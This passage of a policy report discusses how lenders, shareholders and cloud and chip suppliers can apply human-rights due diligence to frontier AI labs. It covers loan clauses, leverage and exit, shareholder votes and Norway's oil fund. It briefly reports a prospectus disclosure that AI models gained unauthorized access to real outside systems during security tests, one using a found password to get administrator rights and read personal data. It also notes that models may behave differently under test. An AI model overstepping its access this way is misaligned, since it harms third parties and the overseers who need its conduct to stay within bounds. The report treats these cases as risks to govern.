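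Independent evaluations avoid some of these problems. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits, such as METR, test frontier models. If they find a dangerous capability, the bank can be fairly sure that it exists, but it should be less confident that a model is safe because they found nothing. The testers may have had too little time or access, or the model may have behaved differently under test. The lab often decides how much access testers get, so the bank should ask about access as well as results.

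For an overview of the field, the bank could read the International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, which would help the bank decide whether a danger is plausible enough to belong on its list. The report does not assess whether a particular lab is a safe borrower, and parts of it are out of date within months because the field moves so quickly.

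Safety ratings compare labs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the main developers, and SaferAI rates how they manage risk. A rating is quick to use and helps a bank notice when one lab does much less than its rivals. But raters depend heavily on what labs disclose, so a lab that writes well about safety may score better than it deserves. Even the highest-rated lab may be unsafe.

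A prospectus has more legal force than any of these, because investors can sue a company over false statements in it. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX's devotes 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Some of Anthropic's disclosures are very specific. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. A bank could ask how the tests reached real systems, how quickly staff noticed and what they changed afterward.

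The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus describe harm mainly as a cost to the company. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company counts shareholders' potential losses from AI but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus also plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on its accuracy. A bank can therefore treat an admission in the prospectus as strong evidence that the lab knew of a danger, but should not be reassured when the prospectus leaves a danger out.

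Chakravorti's alternative, a register of AI risks compiled with Oxfam, starts from the people affected. In October 2026 it had 103 entries, drawn from sources such as court cases, investigations and technical reports. It ranks them by severity and records who was harmed. This is closer to what human-rights due diligence needs. But a register of past harms is a poor guide to a catastrophe that has never happened, so the bank would still need the labs' tests and experts' forecasts.

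### Ranking two very different harms

Suppose the bank's research finds two possible harms. A government agency plans to use the lab's model to check welfare claims, and an expert hired by the bank estimates a 30 percent chance that errors will cut benefits for 10,000 people. The expert also estimates a 0.1 percent chance, over the life of the loan, that one of the lab's models will do catastrophic harm to all eight billion people alive.

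The OECD ranks harms by likelihood as well as severity but gives no formula. The table below scores both harms from 1 to 5 on likelihood and on the three parts of severity, then combines the scores in two ways. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Wrongful benefit cuts | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 3 | 5 |
| Scope | 2 | 5 |
| Irremediability | 2 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 4 | 1 |
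| All four scores added | 11 | 16 |
| Average severity × likelihood | 9.3 | 5 |
| Expected number of people harmed | 3,000 | 8 million |

The ranking depends on how the bank combines the same scores. If it adds them, the catastrophe ranks first. If it averages the three severity scores and multiplies the result by likelihood, much as on an ordinary risk grid, the benefit cuts rank first.

A five-point scale hides large differences in how many people harms affect. The catastrophe would reach 800,000 times as many people as the benefit cuts, but its scope score is only two and a half times as high. One OECD example of significant scope is a biased welfare system that cancels aid for thousands of families, so a bank that used this as its benchmark might give both harms a 5.

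Multiplying the actual numbers avoids this. Thirty percent of 10,000 is 3,000 people, and 0.1 percent of eight billion is eight million, about 2,700 times as many. This comparison leaves out that the catastrophe is much worse for each person and that an agency can repay lost benefits. The result is also fairly robust, because on these figures the chance of catastrophe would have to be below about one in 2.7 million for the benefit cuts to affect more people on average.

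Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe anywhere near that accurately. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher has put it above 10 percent. These are personal judgments about AI as a whole, and the part that one lab adds during one loan must be smaller. A skeptic could reasonably choose a figure far below 0.1 percent, and people disagree about whether tiny probabilities of extinction should dominate a decision. The bank should therefore record the range of estimates it considered and check whether the ranking changes within that range.

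Even if the ranking were clear, the bank would still have to consider the benefit cuts. The OECD expects a company that faces one unlikely but very severe risk and another that is likely but less severe to show that it is considering and monitoring both, and that it can respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. A bank with one lab to examine can ask about both risks in the same letter. The ranking matters more when the bank decides how to use scarce resources, such as a month of an outside expert's time.

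The bank should choose its method before it sees the scores. Otherwise its staff could try several formulas and keep the one that lets the loan through. Publishing the method would help, and the OECD already recommends that companies explain their criteria and consult stakeholders about them.

### Terms for the loan

Banks have recently shown that they can set loan terms on how a data center's computing power is used. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause on US chip export rules to a potential loan of up to $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres. The clause could let the banks declare a default if Bridge breaks the rules. Bridge had sold computing capacity to a company that US authorities are investigating over alleged chip smuggling, which the company denies.

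A safety clause would be harder to write. Export rules are law, and a government publishes the list of restricted buyers, whereas a lab and its bank could argue for months about whether a model was safe. The clause would work better if it required specific actions. Given the ranking above, the bank could ask for these terms, which the builder would have to pass on to the lab through the lease:

- Before the first payment, the lab answers the OECD's questions and lets an outside expert read its latest safety tests in confidence.
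- The lab tells the bank within thirty days if it weakens its safety framework.
- Independent evaluators test each frontier model trained at the site before the lab releases it.
- The lab reports serious incidents within a few days, including any in which a model gains unauthorized access to outside systems.
- If a model could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the lab holds it back until evaluators have confirmed that its safeguards work.
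- When the lab sells a model for deciding welfare claims, its contract requires human review before an agency cuts anyone's benefits.

The last term deals with the harm that came second in the ranking, and it would cost the lab very little.

The bank should also consider what happens if the terms lead the lab to delay a model. The lab would still owe rent on a data center earning less than planned, which would give it a reason to hurry. The bank could let the builder defer some loan payments, and require it to defer the matching rent, for as long as the evaluators recommend waiting. This would cost the bank some income, but less than a default would.

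Declaring a default immediately after a bad test result could do more harm than good. According to Mills, Anthropic has warned investors that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere, speed up its debt repayments and jeopardize its access to computing power. A lab in that position would have a strong reason to hide a bad result. It would be safer for the bank to withhold the next installment first and declare a default only for concealment or repeated breaches. The bank's ability to enforce even these terms would depend on how much the lab needed its money.

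An investor that buys new shares could put most of the same terms in its purchase agreement. It could also make later payments depend on independent safety tests, whereas Google's later payments to Anthropic depend mostly on revenue. Anthropic might struggle to argue that such terms conflict with its duties to shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

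A borrower that disliked the terms might go to another bank. The American banks' export clause only required the borrower to obey the law, yet Dina reports that Asian and European banks had not followed their example, according to roughly twelve of those banks' staff who spoke to Bloomberg.

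## How can financiers and suppliers use leverage, and when should they leave?

If a lab refuses the safety terms that a bank asks for, the bank must decide whether to press harder, lend anyway or decline to lend. Under Principle 19 of the UNGPs, a company directly linked to a harm should first use its leverage, then build more if it has too little, and consider leaving if that fails, taking into account the harm that leaving may do. If the relationship is crucial, the company must also decide how long it can wait for change.

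The more complex the situation, the stronger the case for independent expert advice, according to the United Nations commentary. Someone inside the company also needs the authority and budget to act on that advice.

The allowance for crucial relationships is easy to abuse, because a company might call any profitable relationship crucial. A cloud company could fairly say that it can't replace its chip supplier, but a bank could hardly say the same of a lab that provides it with interest and fees. A cloud company that gets much of its revenue from one lab is a harder case, but the commentary describes an essential product or service that a company buys, not one that it sells. Treating a customer as crucial because of its revenue would give the lab's biggest suppliers the most time to wait before leaving.

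Principle 19 also assumes that the company can watch an abuse and judge whether it is getting better. A catastrophic AI risk might hurt nobody until it was too late to act. A bank would therefore have to judge progress by an AI lab's precautions, such as whether the lab has accepted outside testing, and set its deadline before the next model's release.

The OECD AI guidance also lets a company leave because of how severe a harm is. That could justify a financier or supplier leaving a lab without trying everything else first, though the OECD doesn't say how severe the harm must be.

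### What each company can do

The OECD lists these ways to use leverage but doesn't rank them. They are ordered here from mild to drastic. A company can raise its concerns with the staff who handle the risk, then senior managers, then the board. It can write its expectations into contracts, reward good conduct with future orders, or ask regulators to act. It can warn its partner, privately or publicly, that it may leave. It can suspend the relationship while the partner fixes the problem, or end the relationship.

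Any financier or supplier can talk to a lab, approach a regulator or threaten to leave. Which other steps it can take depends on what it provides. The table below is an inference from the OECD's list and from how these deals usually work.

| Step | Lender | Shareholder | Cloud provider | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set conditions | In the loan agreement | When buying new shares | In the service contract | In the sales contract |
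| Reward good conduct | Next loan, or a lower rate | Money in the next funding round | More capacity | Earlier delivery of new chips |
| Suspend | Withhold the next installment | Withhold a promised later payment | Limit or switch off services | Hold back orders, updates and support |
| Leave | Refuse to renew, or sell the loan | Sell the shares | End the contract or let it expire | Stop selling |

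Both suspensions in the financiers' columns work only if the contract allows them. A lender that has paid out the whole loan has no money left to withhold, and a shareholder that bought its shares on the stock exchange never had any payment to withhold. A cloud provider can act at any point in a long contract, if its terms permit. The data-center lender in the earlier example has to work through the builder and the lease. OHCHR treats this kind of distance as a sign of how much leverage a bank has, but not as a test of whether the bank is involved in the harm.

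A threat to leave also has to be believable. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and is counting on Anthropic's cloud payments, so both companies would know that Amazon would lose a lot by cutting Anthropic off. A chipmaker with a long queue of buyers would lose little by carrying out the same threat, because it could quickly sell the lab's chips to someone else.

### When leverage is greatest

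Under the UN commentary, companies should assess their impacts before a new relationship, before major decisions, and periodically after that. A financier or supplier is likely to have the most leverage at the first two points, because the lab still wants something from it. Before signing, a bank can make outside safety tests a condition of the loan. After paying out the loan, it can only make requests or enforce terms the lab has already accepted.

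Financiers and suppliers regain leverage over a lab when it needs more money or chips. For a lender, this happens when a loan comes up for renewal, for an investor at each funding round, and for a chipmaker whenever it releases a better chip. Staged payments spread leverage over several years, but only if the contract makes the payments depend on safety. For example, if Anthropic met the commercial conditions on Google's later payments, Google could not add a safety test without Anthropic's consent.

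A lab with many willing investors can choose the one that asks for the least. The OECD's guidance doesn't discuss this problem, but its figures suggest that such labs are common. Annual venture capital investment in AI rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024, and AI accounted for 56 percent of all venture capital by the third quarter of 2025. But even a popular lab's bargaining position can weaken. When OpenAI had to lower its fundraising target and valuation this year, an investor could have asked for safety terms that the company might have rejected a year earlier.

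Computing power is harder to replace than money, so suppliers probably keep their leverage longer than financiers do. A lab that leaves a cloud provider has to find a huge block of free capacity and may have to adapt its software to different chips. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by buying from three large cloud companies and SpaceXAI.

### Acting together

Financiers can stop a lab from playing them off against each other by all asking for the same thing. The OECD recommends joint action to companies that lack leverage on their own, and cites the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI as an example. Since 2022, investors in the coalition have approached 44 of the 150 digital companies in a benchmark, concentrating on those without public principles for AI. The OECD credits them with helping to persuade 14 more companies to announce principles by 2023, bringing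 the total to 47.

That is a real result, but it was easy for the companies to grant, because a company can publish principles quickly and without changing any product. A lab would give up much more by accepting an outside test that might delay a frontier model, and the coalition's record doesn't show whether investors could persuade a lab to accept one.

Competitors must also obey competition law when they cooperate. According to the OECD, credible initiatives on responsible conduct typically don't break it. Companies in doubt can ask the competition authority for advice, and they should include these initiatives in their existing compliance programs. They should also be open about them, because authorities are more suspicious of agreements that competitors keep completely private, though openness doesn't make an anticompetitive agreement legal.

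Four cloud companies could endorse the same independent safety test and each decide alone what to do if a lab fails it. That looks fairly safe under competition law. Agreeing that none of them will supply the lab until it delays its next model would be much riskier, especially if some of them build rival models, because an authority could see the agreement as a boycott to hold back a competitor. The companies should also avoid sharing the lab's release dates and unpublished results with each other. An independent evaluator could instead report to each company separately.

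Banks have somewhat more room to coordinate within a single deal, since lenders who share a loan normally negotiate its terms together. Citigroup and JPMorgan negotiated their export-control clause this way. An agreement among banks covering every loan to every lab would need more legal care.

A financier could avoid much of this difficulty by asking the government to require the same tests of every lab. A lab could then no longer escape the tests by changing banks, and competitors wouldn't need a private agreement. The OECD lists approaching regulators and policymakers as a way to use leverage. But a supplier with its own models might lobby for rules that favor them.

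### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli military unit

Cloud companies have rarely cut off a powerful customer over human rights. Microsoft did so in September 2025, when it withdrew some services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The case is a useful precedent for how a provider might leave, although the unit was not an AI lab and the alleged harm was mass surveillance.

Microsoft missed the problem at first. In May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza. On August 6, *The Guardian* reported on the unit's stored phone calls, following a joint investigation with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. The Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands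 by July, according to the investigation's figures in Berger (2025), *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*.

That report led to a second review and then to the withdrawal. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), argues that the first review cleared the company partly because the best-informed employees told the reviewers the least. Microsoft also needed the newspaper because, as its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), some of *The Guardian*'s sources had information that the company's privacy commitments to customers prevented it from accessing.

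Microsoft based its decision on its standard terms of service, which prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It cut off some cloud storage and AI services and gave the Israeli defense ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In its final report, Microsoft said it still provides the ministry with software, professional services, and cloud and AI services, including translation.

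The unit may have lost very little. Berger cites Israeli news outlets that quoted military officials as saying the unit had expected Microsoft to act and backed up its data, and that the military's operations were unharmed. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss. But intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to CBS News. Neither Amazon nor the military replied to the newspaper's request for comment. If the data did move, the surveillance continued without Microsoft's involvement.

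In May 2026 the digital-rights group EFF, Amnesty International and three other organizations asked Microsoft to go further by publishing the investigation's findings and suspending business relationships tied to serious abuses. IHRB was more favorable and considered Microsoft's response more consistent with due diligence than that of Palantir, a data-analysis company that also works with the Israeli military. Since then, senior managers at the Israeli subsidiary have left and Microsoft has put the subsidiary under its French management. It has also given employees a way to report concerns anonymously. Anonymous reporting could matter at a cloud company whose engineers work closely with a lab, because they might notice a problem long before head office does.

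A cloud company could try a similar partial withdrawal from a frontier lab by refusing capacity for training the next model while still running the current one for the hospitals and businesses that rely on it. But a lab can use many of the same processors for both, so the company would have to cap the lab's total capacity or secure a right to check how the lab was using it.

The company would also need contractual grounds for acting. Microsoft's terms already banned the alleged conduct, but a ban on surveillance or illegal use would not prohibit a lab from training a model before finishing its safety tests. If the company had a clause that did, its withdrawal would probably hurt the lab more than Microsoft's hurt Unit 8200, because the unit could back up its recordings and a lab has no equivalent backup for 200,000 processors.

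Berger worries that if such cut-offs became common, security agencies would avoid relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones. Labs might likewise build their own data centers or accept only contracts that give the supplier no right to suspend service. Berger also questions whether technology companies are well placed to make these judgments, and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say. The same doubt applies to a cloud company judging a lab's biology tests, which is another reason to have an independent evaluator run them.

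Refusing a powerful customer can lose a company business, as Anthropic found in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted contract language allowing "any lawful use" of Claude, which Anthropic thought would permit fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk, effectively shutting it out of military contracts. According to IHRB, Anthropic sued and a federal court issued a temporary restraining order. A lab has no such power to blacklist a cloud provider that refuses it, but it could place its next order with another provider.

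### When a company cannot leave

The OECD is cautious about ending business relationships with AI companies, and says the full implications need more research. It warns that leaving may sometimes be impossible, because other businesses depend on the handful of companies that develop general-purpose AI or make semiconductors. A cloud company that needs Nvidia's chips is in this position, as is a software firm that has built its product on one lab's model.

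The warning fits a lab's financiers less well, because a bank can find other borrowers and an active fund can buy other shares. Financiers are more likely to be stuck because of their contracts or, for an index fund, the index it promised to follow. The OECD has separate advice for companies that are contributing to a harm and can't easily stop because of a long-term contract. It says they should draw up a plan for stopping and may benefit from explaining the difficulty publicly. A cloud company with commitments into the 2030s could plan to let each block of capacity lapse when it comes up for renewal.

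A company that can't leave should report the situation internally, keep monitoring its partner and revisit the decision to stay when circumstances change. The OECD adds that the company may benefit from explaining publicly why it stayed, how this fits its policies, how it is trying to use its leverage and how it will monitor the relationship.

Such an explanation could easily become an excuse, because a company that says only "We believe in engagement" has committed to nothing. A cloud company would be more convincing if it said that it had asked the lab for outside tests, that the lab had agreed to them for its next model, and that it would not expand the contract if the lab released the model without them. Outsiders could then check whether the cloud company kept its word.

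### Should a financier leave a risky lab?

The decision is simplest before the relationship begins. If a lab refuses reasonable safety terms, a bank that has not yet lent can decline, and no one loses a loan they already rely on. The decision is harder for a bank that lent two years ago and has asked for outside tests ever since without progress.

The OECD leans toward staying if the company can show improvement or a realistic prospect of it. A bank that stays can keep asking questions and may learn of a problem early. If it leaves, a less careful lender may take its place and ask for nothing, or press for faster releases. A lab that suddenly lost its funding might cut its safety staff first, since they bring in no revenue. These fears are reasonable, but they rest on guesses about how labs and lenders would behave.

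Staying also carries risks. A lender that never leaves can't credibly threaten to, and one that keeps a dangerous client for years without acting may go from being linked to a harm to contributing to it. A bank can keep putting off its exit in the hope that the next meeting will go better. If it has dropped its safety terms to keep the client, it is no longer more careful than the lender it feared would replace it.

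An example with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose the lab has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without outside tests and a 5 percent chance with them. If the bank stays, it has a 10 percent chance of persuading the lab to accept the tests, so the overall chance of a dangerous release is 9.5 percent. If the bank leaves, there is a 20 percent chance that the lab can't replace the money in time and accepts the tests to win the bank back. Otherwise, another lender steps in with no safety terms. The overall chance if the bank leaves is therefore 9 percent.

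Leaving is slightly better in this example, even though the lab will probably find the money elsewhere. But if the new lender pushed for an early release and raised the chance of a dangerous one to 11 percent, leaving would bring the overall chance to 9.8 percent, and the bank should stay. The bank therefore needs more than the claim that someone else would lend. It needs a reason to think that its own persuasion is working, or that its replacement would do more damage than a bank whose requests the lab ignores.

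When to leave also depends on what the company provides. Selling shares on the stock exchange takes no money from the lab, so a shareholder with a vote and some influence will often do more good by staying, while one with neither gives up little by selling. A cloud provider's departure could slow a lab for months, which makes it the most effective exit and the one most likely to hurt the lab's customers. The provider should give those customers time to move, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A lender falls between the two, and its best chance to leave is when the loan comes up for renewal.

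A financier that decides to stay should record its reasons, including who would probably replace it and what that replacement would ask of the lab. It should also record what the lab must do before training or releasing its next frontier model. If the lab goes ahead without meeting these conditions, the financier should at least refuse to provide new money, even if it can't yet leave its existing contract.

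## What do asset owners and shareholders ask of technology companies?

Investors that keep their shares in a technology company mostly try to influence it by telling its directors what they expect and by voting on proposals at its annual meeting. Norway's oil fund also excluded companies on ethical grounds until November 2025, when the Norwegian parliament paused new exclusions, partly out of concern that the fund might have to sell its largest technology holdings.

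### What large investors expect on AI

NBIM, which runs the Norwegian fund, published its expectations on AI in August 2023. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho's *Responsible artificial intelligence* holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. Boards should have expertise that matches the company's exposure to the risks. Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and should give auditors or regulators enough information to check. Systems that could pose particularly severe risks need additional controls, and NBIM wants independent verification and regular audits.

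Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) bases its expectations of companies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) and the OECD Guidelines, and says that companies developing or owning AI systems have a particular responsibility. It also expects companies to provide remedy where the standards require it (*Sustainability due diligence*). During the POSCO dispute in 2013, NBIM argued that the OECD Guidelines did not apply to its own minority stakes.

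The harms NBIM names include loss of privacy, discrimination and large-scale misinformation. It does not name catastrophic AI risk, but comes closest when it warns of "severe and uncharted risks" and asks for effective human control of AI systems. A frontier developer could reasonably conclude that a model able to help with a pathogen needs the additional controls, but its board could also answer most of NBIM's questions with a good privacy audit and a policy on bias.

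A year after the fund published the document, its chief governance officer, Carine Smith Ihenacho, said that companies generally needed to do more and that boards had to build up their AI competence, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). The fund then owned about 1.5 percent of the world's listed stocks, so most large technology companies probably had reason to listen.

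British investors ask for similar things. L&G, the insurer and asset manager formerly called Legal & General, published its first expectations on AI in 2023, centered on governance, risk management and transparency. It discussed them with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in 2024. In *The AI challenge*, the pension provider Scottish Widows recommends asking companies about bias assessments, explainable decisions and human oversight of high-impact uses. It suggests that investors use their votes if the answers are poor.

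Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and ethical AI investor expectations* has six headings: emissions and energy, governance and oversight, bias and fairness, transparency and explainability, data and privacy, and appropriate use. Loss of control and mass-casualty misuse aren't among them. Royal London cites fines, lawsuits, damaged reputations and rising energy costs as reasons its concerns matter financially. Those are risks to technology companies, so harm to people that costs the companies little would be easy to miss.

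*AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) puts L&G and Norges Bank among the leaders in this work, along with Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers. It attributes Europe's lead partly to the EU AI Act and partly to a broader view of what funds owe their members, and says American investors face "significant headwinds". Because the main suppliers of the leading American labs are also in the United States, the investors with the most detailed expectations of these companies are mostly foreign shareholders.

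The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which the OECD cites as a model of joint action, makes more specific requests. It is convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social and environmental goals. The Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2024) calls on companies to show how they apply their AI principles in particular products and services, and to assess AI's effects on human rights, especially in high-risk uses. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025).

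A human-rights impact assessment could cover catastrophe, but the coalition seems to have had other harms in mind. The World Benchmarking Alliance's list of harms begins with bias, discrimination and privacy violations.

### How many investors follow the UNGPs themselves?

Investors have the same responsibility under the UNGPs that they ask technology companies to meet. Wells, Abrams and Aissaoui-Helcke, who work for the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), analyzed what 2,777 investors with $74.2 trillion in assets reported in 2025. They divided the responsibility into adopting a policy, carrying out due diligence, and enabling or providing remedy. Only 7 percent of the investors, about 190, acted on all three.

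| What investors reported | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a human-rights policy | 56% | 70% |
| Publish that policy (share of policies) | 37% | 46% |
| Use the UNGPs or OECD Guidelines to identify harm to people | 31% | 39% |
| Enable remedy for people affected | 11% | 14% |

All four figures rose, but many more investors have a policy than use either standard to look for harm. Only 28 percent used information directly from affected people or their representatives. These investors joined a responsible investment network and reported their own conduct, so the figures for investors in general are probably lower.

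The test behind the 7 percent figure is slightly harsh, because an investor that is only directly linked to a harm does not have to provide remedy under the UNGPs, and most shareholders are in that position. But Wells and colleagues also count enabling remedy, which for a linked investor means pressing the company to provide it, and a pension fund can do that without paying anyone.

The data cover human rights in general, so an investor among the 7 percent may never have asked a company about AI. Investors rarely consult affected people, but this matters less for catastrophic AI risk than it would for a mine, because no particular community is more affected than the rest of humanity. Investors would learn more about this risk from independent evaluators.

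### Votes at Microsoft and Palantir

Religious orders own far less stock than NBIM or L&G, but several have put their requests to a vote of all shareholders. In the United States, a shareholder with a fairly small stake can put a proposal on the company's ballot. The vote is usually advisory, so the board can ignore a proposal even if it wins a majority.

At Microsoft's 2025 annual meeting, shareholders voted on two human-rights proposals that the board opposed. One was for a report on whether Microsoft's human-rights due diligence works, and in particular whether customers such as armed forces misuse its AI and cloud services. The other was for an assessment of its data centers in Saudi Arabia and other countries with poor human-rights records. Shareholders will vote on the due-diligence proposal again on December 8, 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective,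 Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the filers' case for the proposal.

| Company and meeting | Request | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on the effectiveness of human-rights due diligence | Over 26% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Human-rights impact assessment of data centers in Saudi Arabia and similar countries | Over 27% |
| Palantir, latest vote cited by the filers | Human-rights impact assessment | 56% of non-insiders |
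| Microsoft, December 8, 2026 | Report on the effectiveness of human-rights due diligence | Vote still to come |

In 2025 the proposal's 60 filers held about $80 million in Microsoft shares. This year the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, and 55 other shareholders hold more than $300 million. Even that is a tiny fraction of a company worth trillions, so nearly all of the 26 percent came from investors who had not filed the proposal.

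The filers' examples are about surveillance and repression. Besides Unit 8200, they cite the US immigration enforcement agency and Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs. They do not cite a frontier lab, but Microsoft's cloud customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, and the request is broad enough that a full answer could explain what Microsoft asks of those two labs.

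The filers withdrew the proposal on Nvidia's customer checks before it reached a vote. Filers often withdraw a proposal after the company offers a concession, but they may also withdraw one because they expect to lose badly.

### How founders' shares distort the count

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia give each ordinary share one vote. Alphabet and Meta also have shares with ten votes each, which give the founders most of the votes at Meta and around half at Alphabet. When the founders oppose a proposal, its share of the total vote is therefore much lower than its support among other investors.

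Suppose a company's founders hold 55 percent of the votes and cast them all against a proposal, which gets 18 percent in favor. If the shareholders with the other 45 percent all voted, the proposal's support among them was 18 divided by 45, or 40 percent. At a company with one vote per share and no dominant holder, the same result would mean 18 percent support among shareholders as a whole.

At Palantir, 56 percent of the votes not held by insiders supported the proposal. If insiders had held half the votes and opposed it, total support would have been 28 percent. That is close to the Microsoft results, even though a majority of Palantir's outside investors supported the request and only about a quarter of Microsoft's voters did.

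Campaigners have an obvious reason to prefer the figure that excludes insiders' votes. It measures outside opinion better, but it doesn't change whether a proposal passes. At Anthropic, the founders' company holds a narrow majority of votes on most matters, so a safety proposal it opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. Outside shareholders would have to persuade the founders, or hope that the trust that elects most of the board took an interest in the issue.

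### Access to the ballot

American shareholders put proposals on company ballots under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The rule lets companies leave out a repeated proposal that won too little support in its last vote. The threshold is 5 percent after one vote, 15 percent after two and 25 percent after three or more. Shareholders can therefore keep resubmitting a proposal that loses with 26 percent of the vote.

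Shareholders' access to the ballot has become less secure. In November 2025, SEC staff said they would stop reviewing most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals during the following season. Companies could then exclude a proposal with less risk of the regulator objecting, though shareholders could still sue. In 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. If it did, access would depend mainly on state law and each company's own rules.

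Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that files many proposals of its own. Religious orders worried about surveillance, whose politics are very different from the group's, may also get their next Microsoft vote because of this settlement. The group has asked Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, for the same commitment (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*).

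### Norway pauses its exclusions

Until late 2025, Norway's fund had an unusually formal process for divesting from companies. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended whether to exclude them or put them under observation. Norges Bank, the central bank, made the decision. In the summer of 2025, a public outcry over investments linked to Israel's war in Gaza led the fund to hastily sell a series of holdings. The fund also excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar, which displeased the US State Department.

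The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that technology companies could be excluded next. In a speech on October 23, he noted that a UN expert's report on the occupied Palestinian territories had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and that the Council was already investigating several technology companies. He argued that a fund barred from investing in the world's largest companies could "hardly remain a global index fund". Technology companies were the fund's six largest shareholdings and made up about 10 percent of its value, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors.

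On November 4, parliament voted to suspend the Council's recommendations and Norges Bank's decisions under the old guidelines. Three days later, the government issued temporary rules and appointed a committee to review the whole system. IPE concluded that Stoltenberg's main aim seemed to be avoiding a forced sale of technology shares.

The Council on Ethics still investigates companies, but it now submits risk assessments instead of recommending exclusion. It applies the same threshold as before, according to its publication *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. It does not publish the assessments, so outsiders can no longer tell whether it has found a serious problem at a technology company.

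The temporary rules are also narrower than the UNGPs. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) are meant to identify companies that "cause or contribute to" serious violations of ethical norms. A cloud provider or chipmaker that was directly linked to a lab's harm, but did not cause or contribute to it, would seem to fall outside them. The fund would still have a responsibility under the UNGPs to use its influence with that company, but the temporary rules would give it no ethical ground for exclusion.

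### The committee's proposals

The committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on October 15, 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from NHH, the business school where one committee member teaches, describes the new division of work. The Council would assess whether there was an unacceptable risk that a company was responsible for, or contributed to, serious ethical breaches, but would no longer recommend what to do. Norges Bank would decide that, and would normally try to influence the company before excluding it.

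A test based on risk suits frontier AI better than one that requires proof of abuse. In the earlier pathogen example, the Council could act on the lab's alarming test results and weak safeguards before anyone died. But Norges Bank might then spend years in talks with the company, even though its next model was due in months.

According to Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, the committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, because wide exclusions could limit the fund's choices and reduce its long-term returns. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, objects that this would make the technology giants "too big to exclude". The more powerful a company became, the harder it would be to use exclusion, the fund's strongest sanction, against it. Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad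 and global after an exclusion, and the committee set no size threshold for this.

Schjerva, who works for the consultancy Rud Pedersen, also criticizes a requirement to consider political retaliation. He argues that if the threat of American tariffs or restricted market access could protect a company, companies from powerful countries would get protection that others lack. The country might never have to carry out its threat, as long as Norges Bank found it credible.

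The committee has a real problem, because selling the six largest holdings would make the fund's returns differ sharply from the market's, and Norwegians depend on those returns for public services. But the bank could take this into account without giving the largest companies an open-ended exception. For example, it could publish the Council's findings about a company it kept, the changes it wanted, and a deadline for making them.

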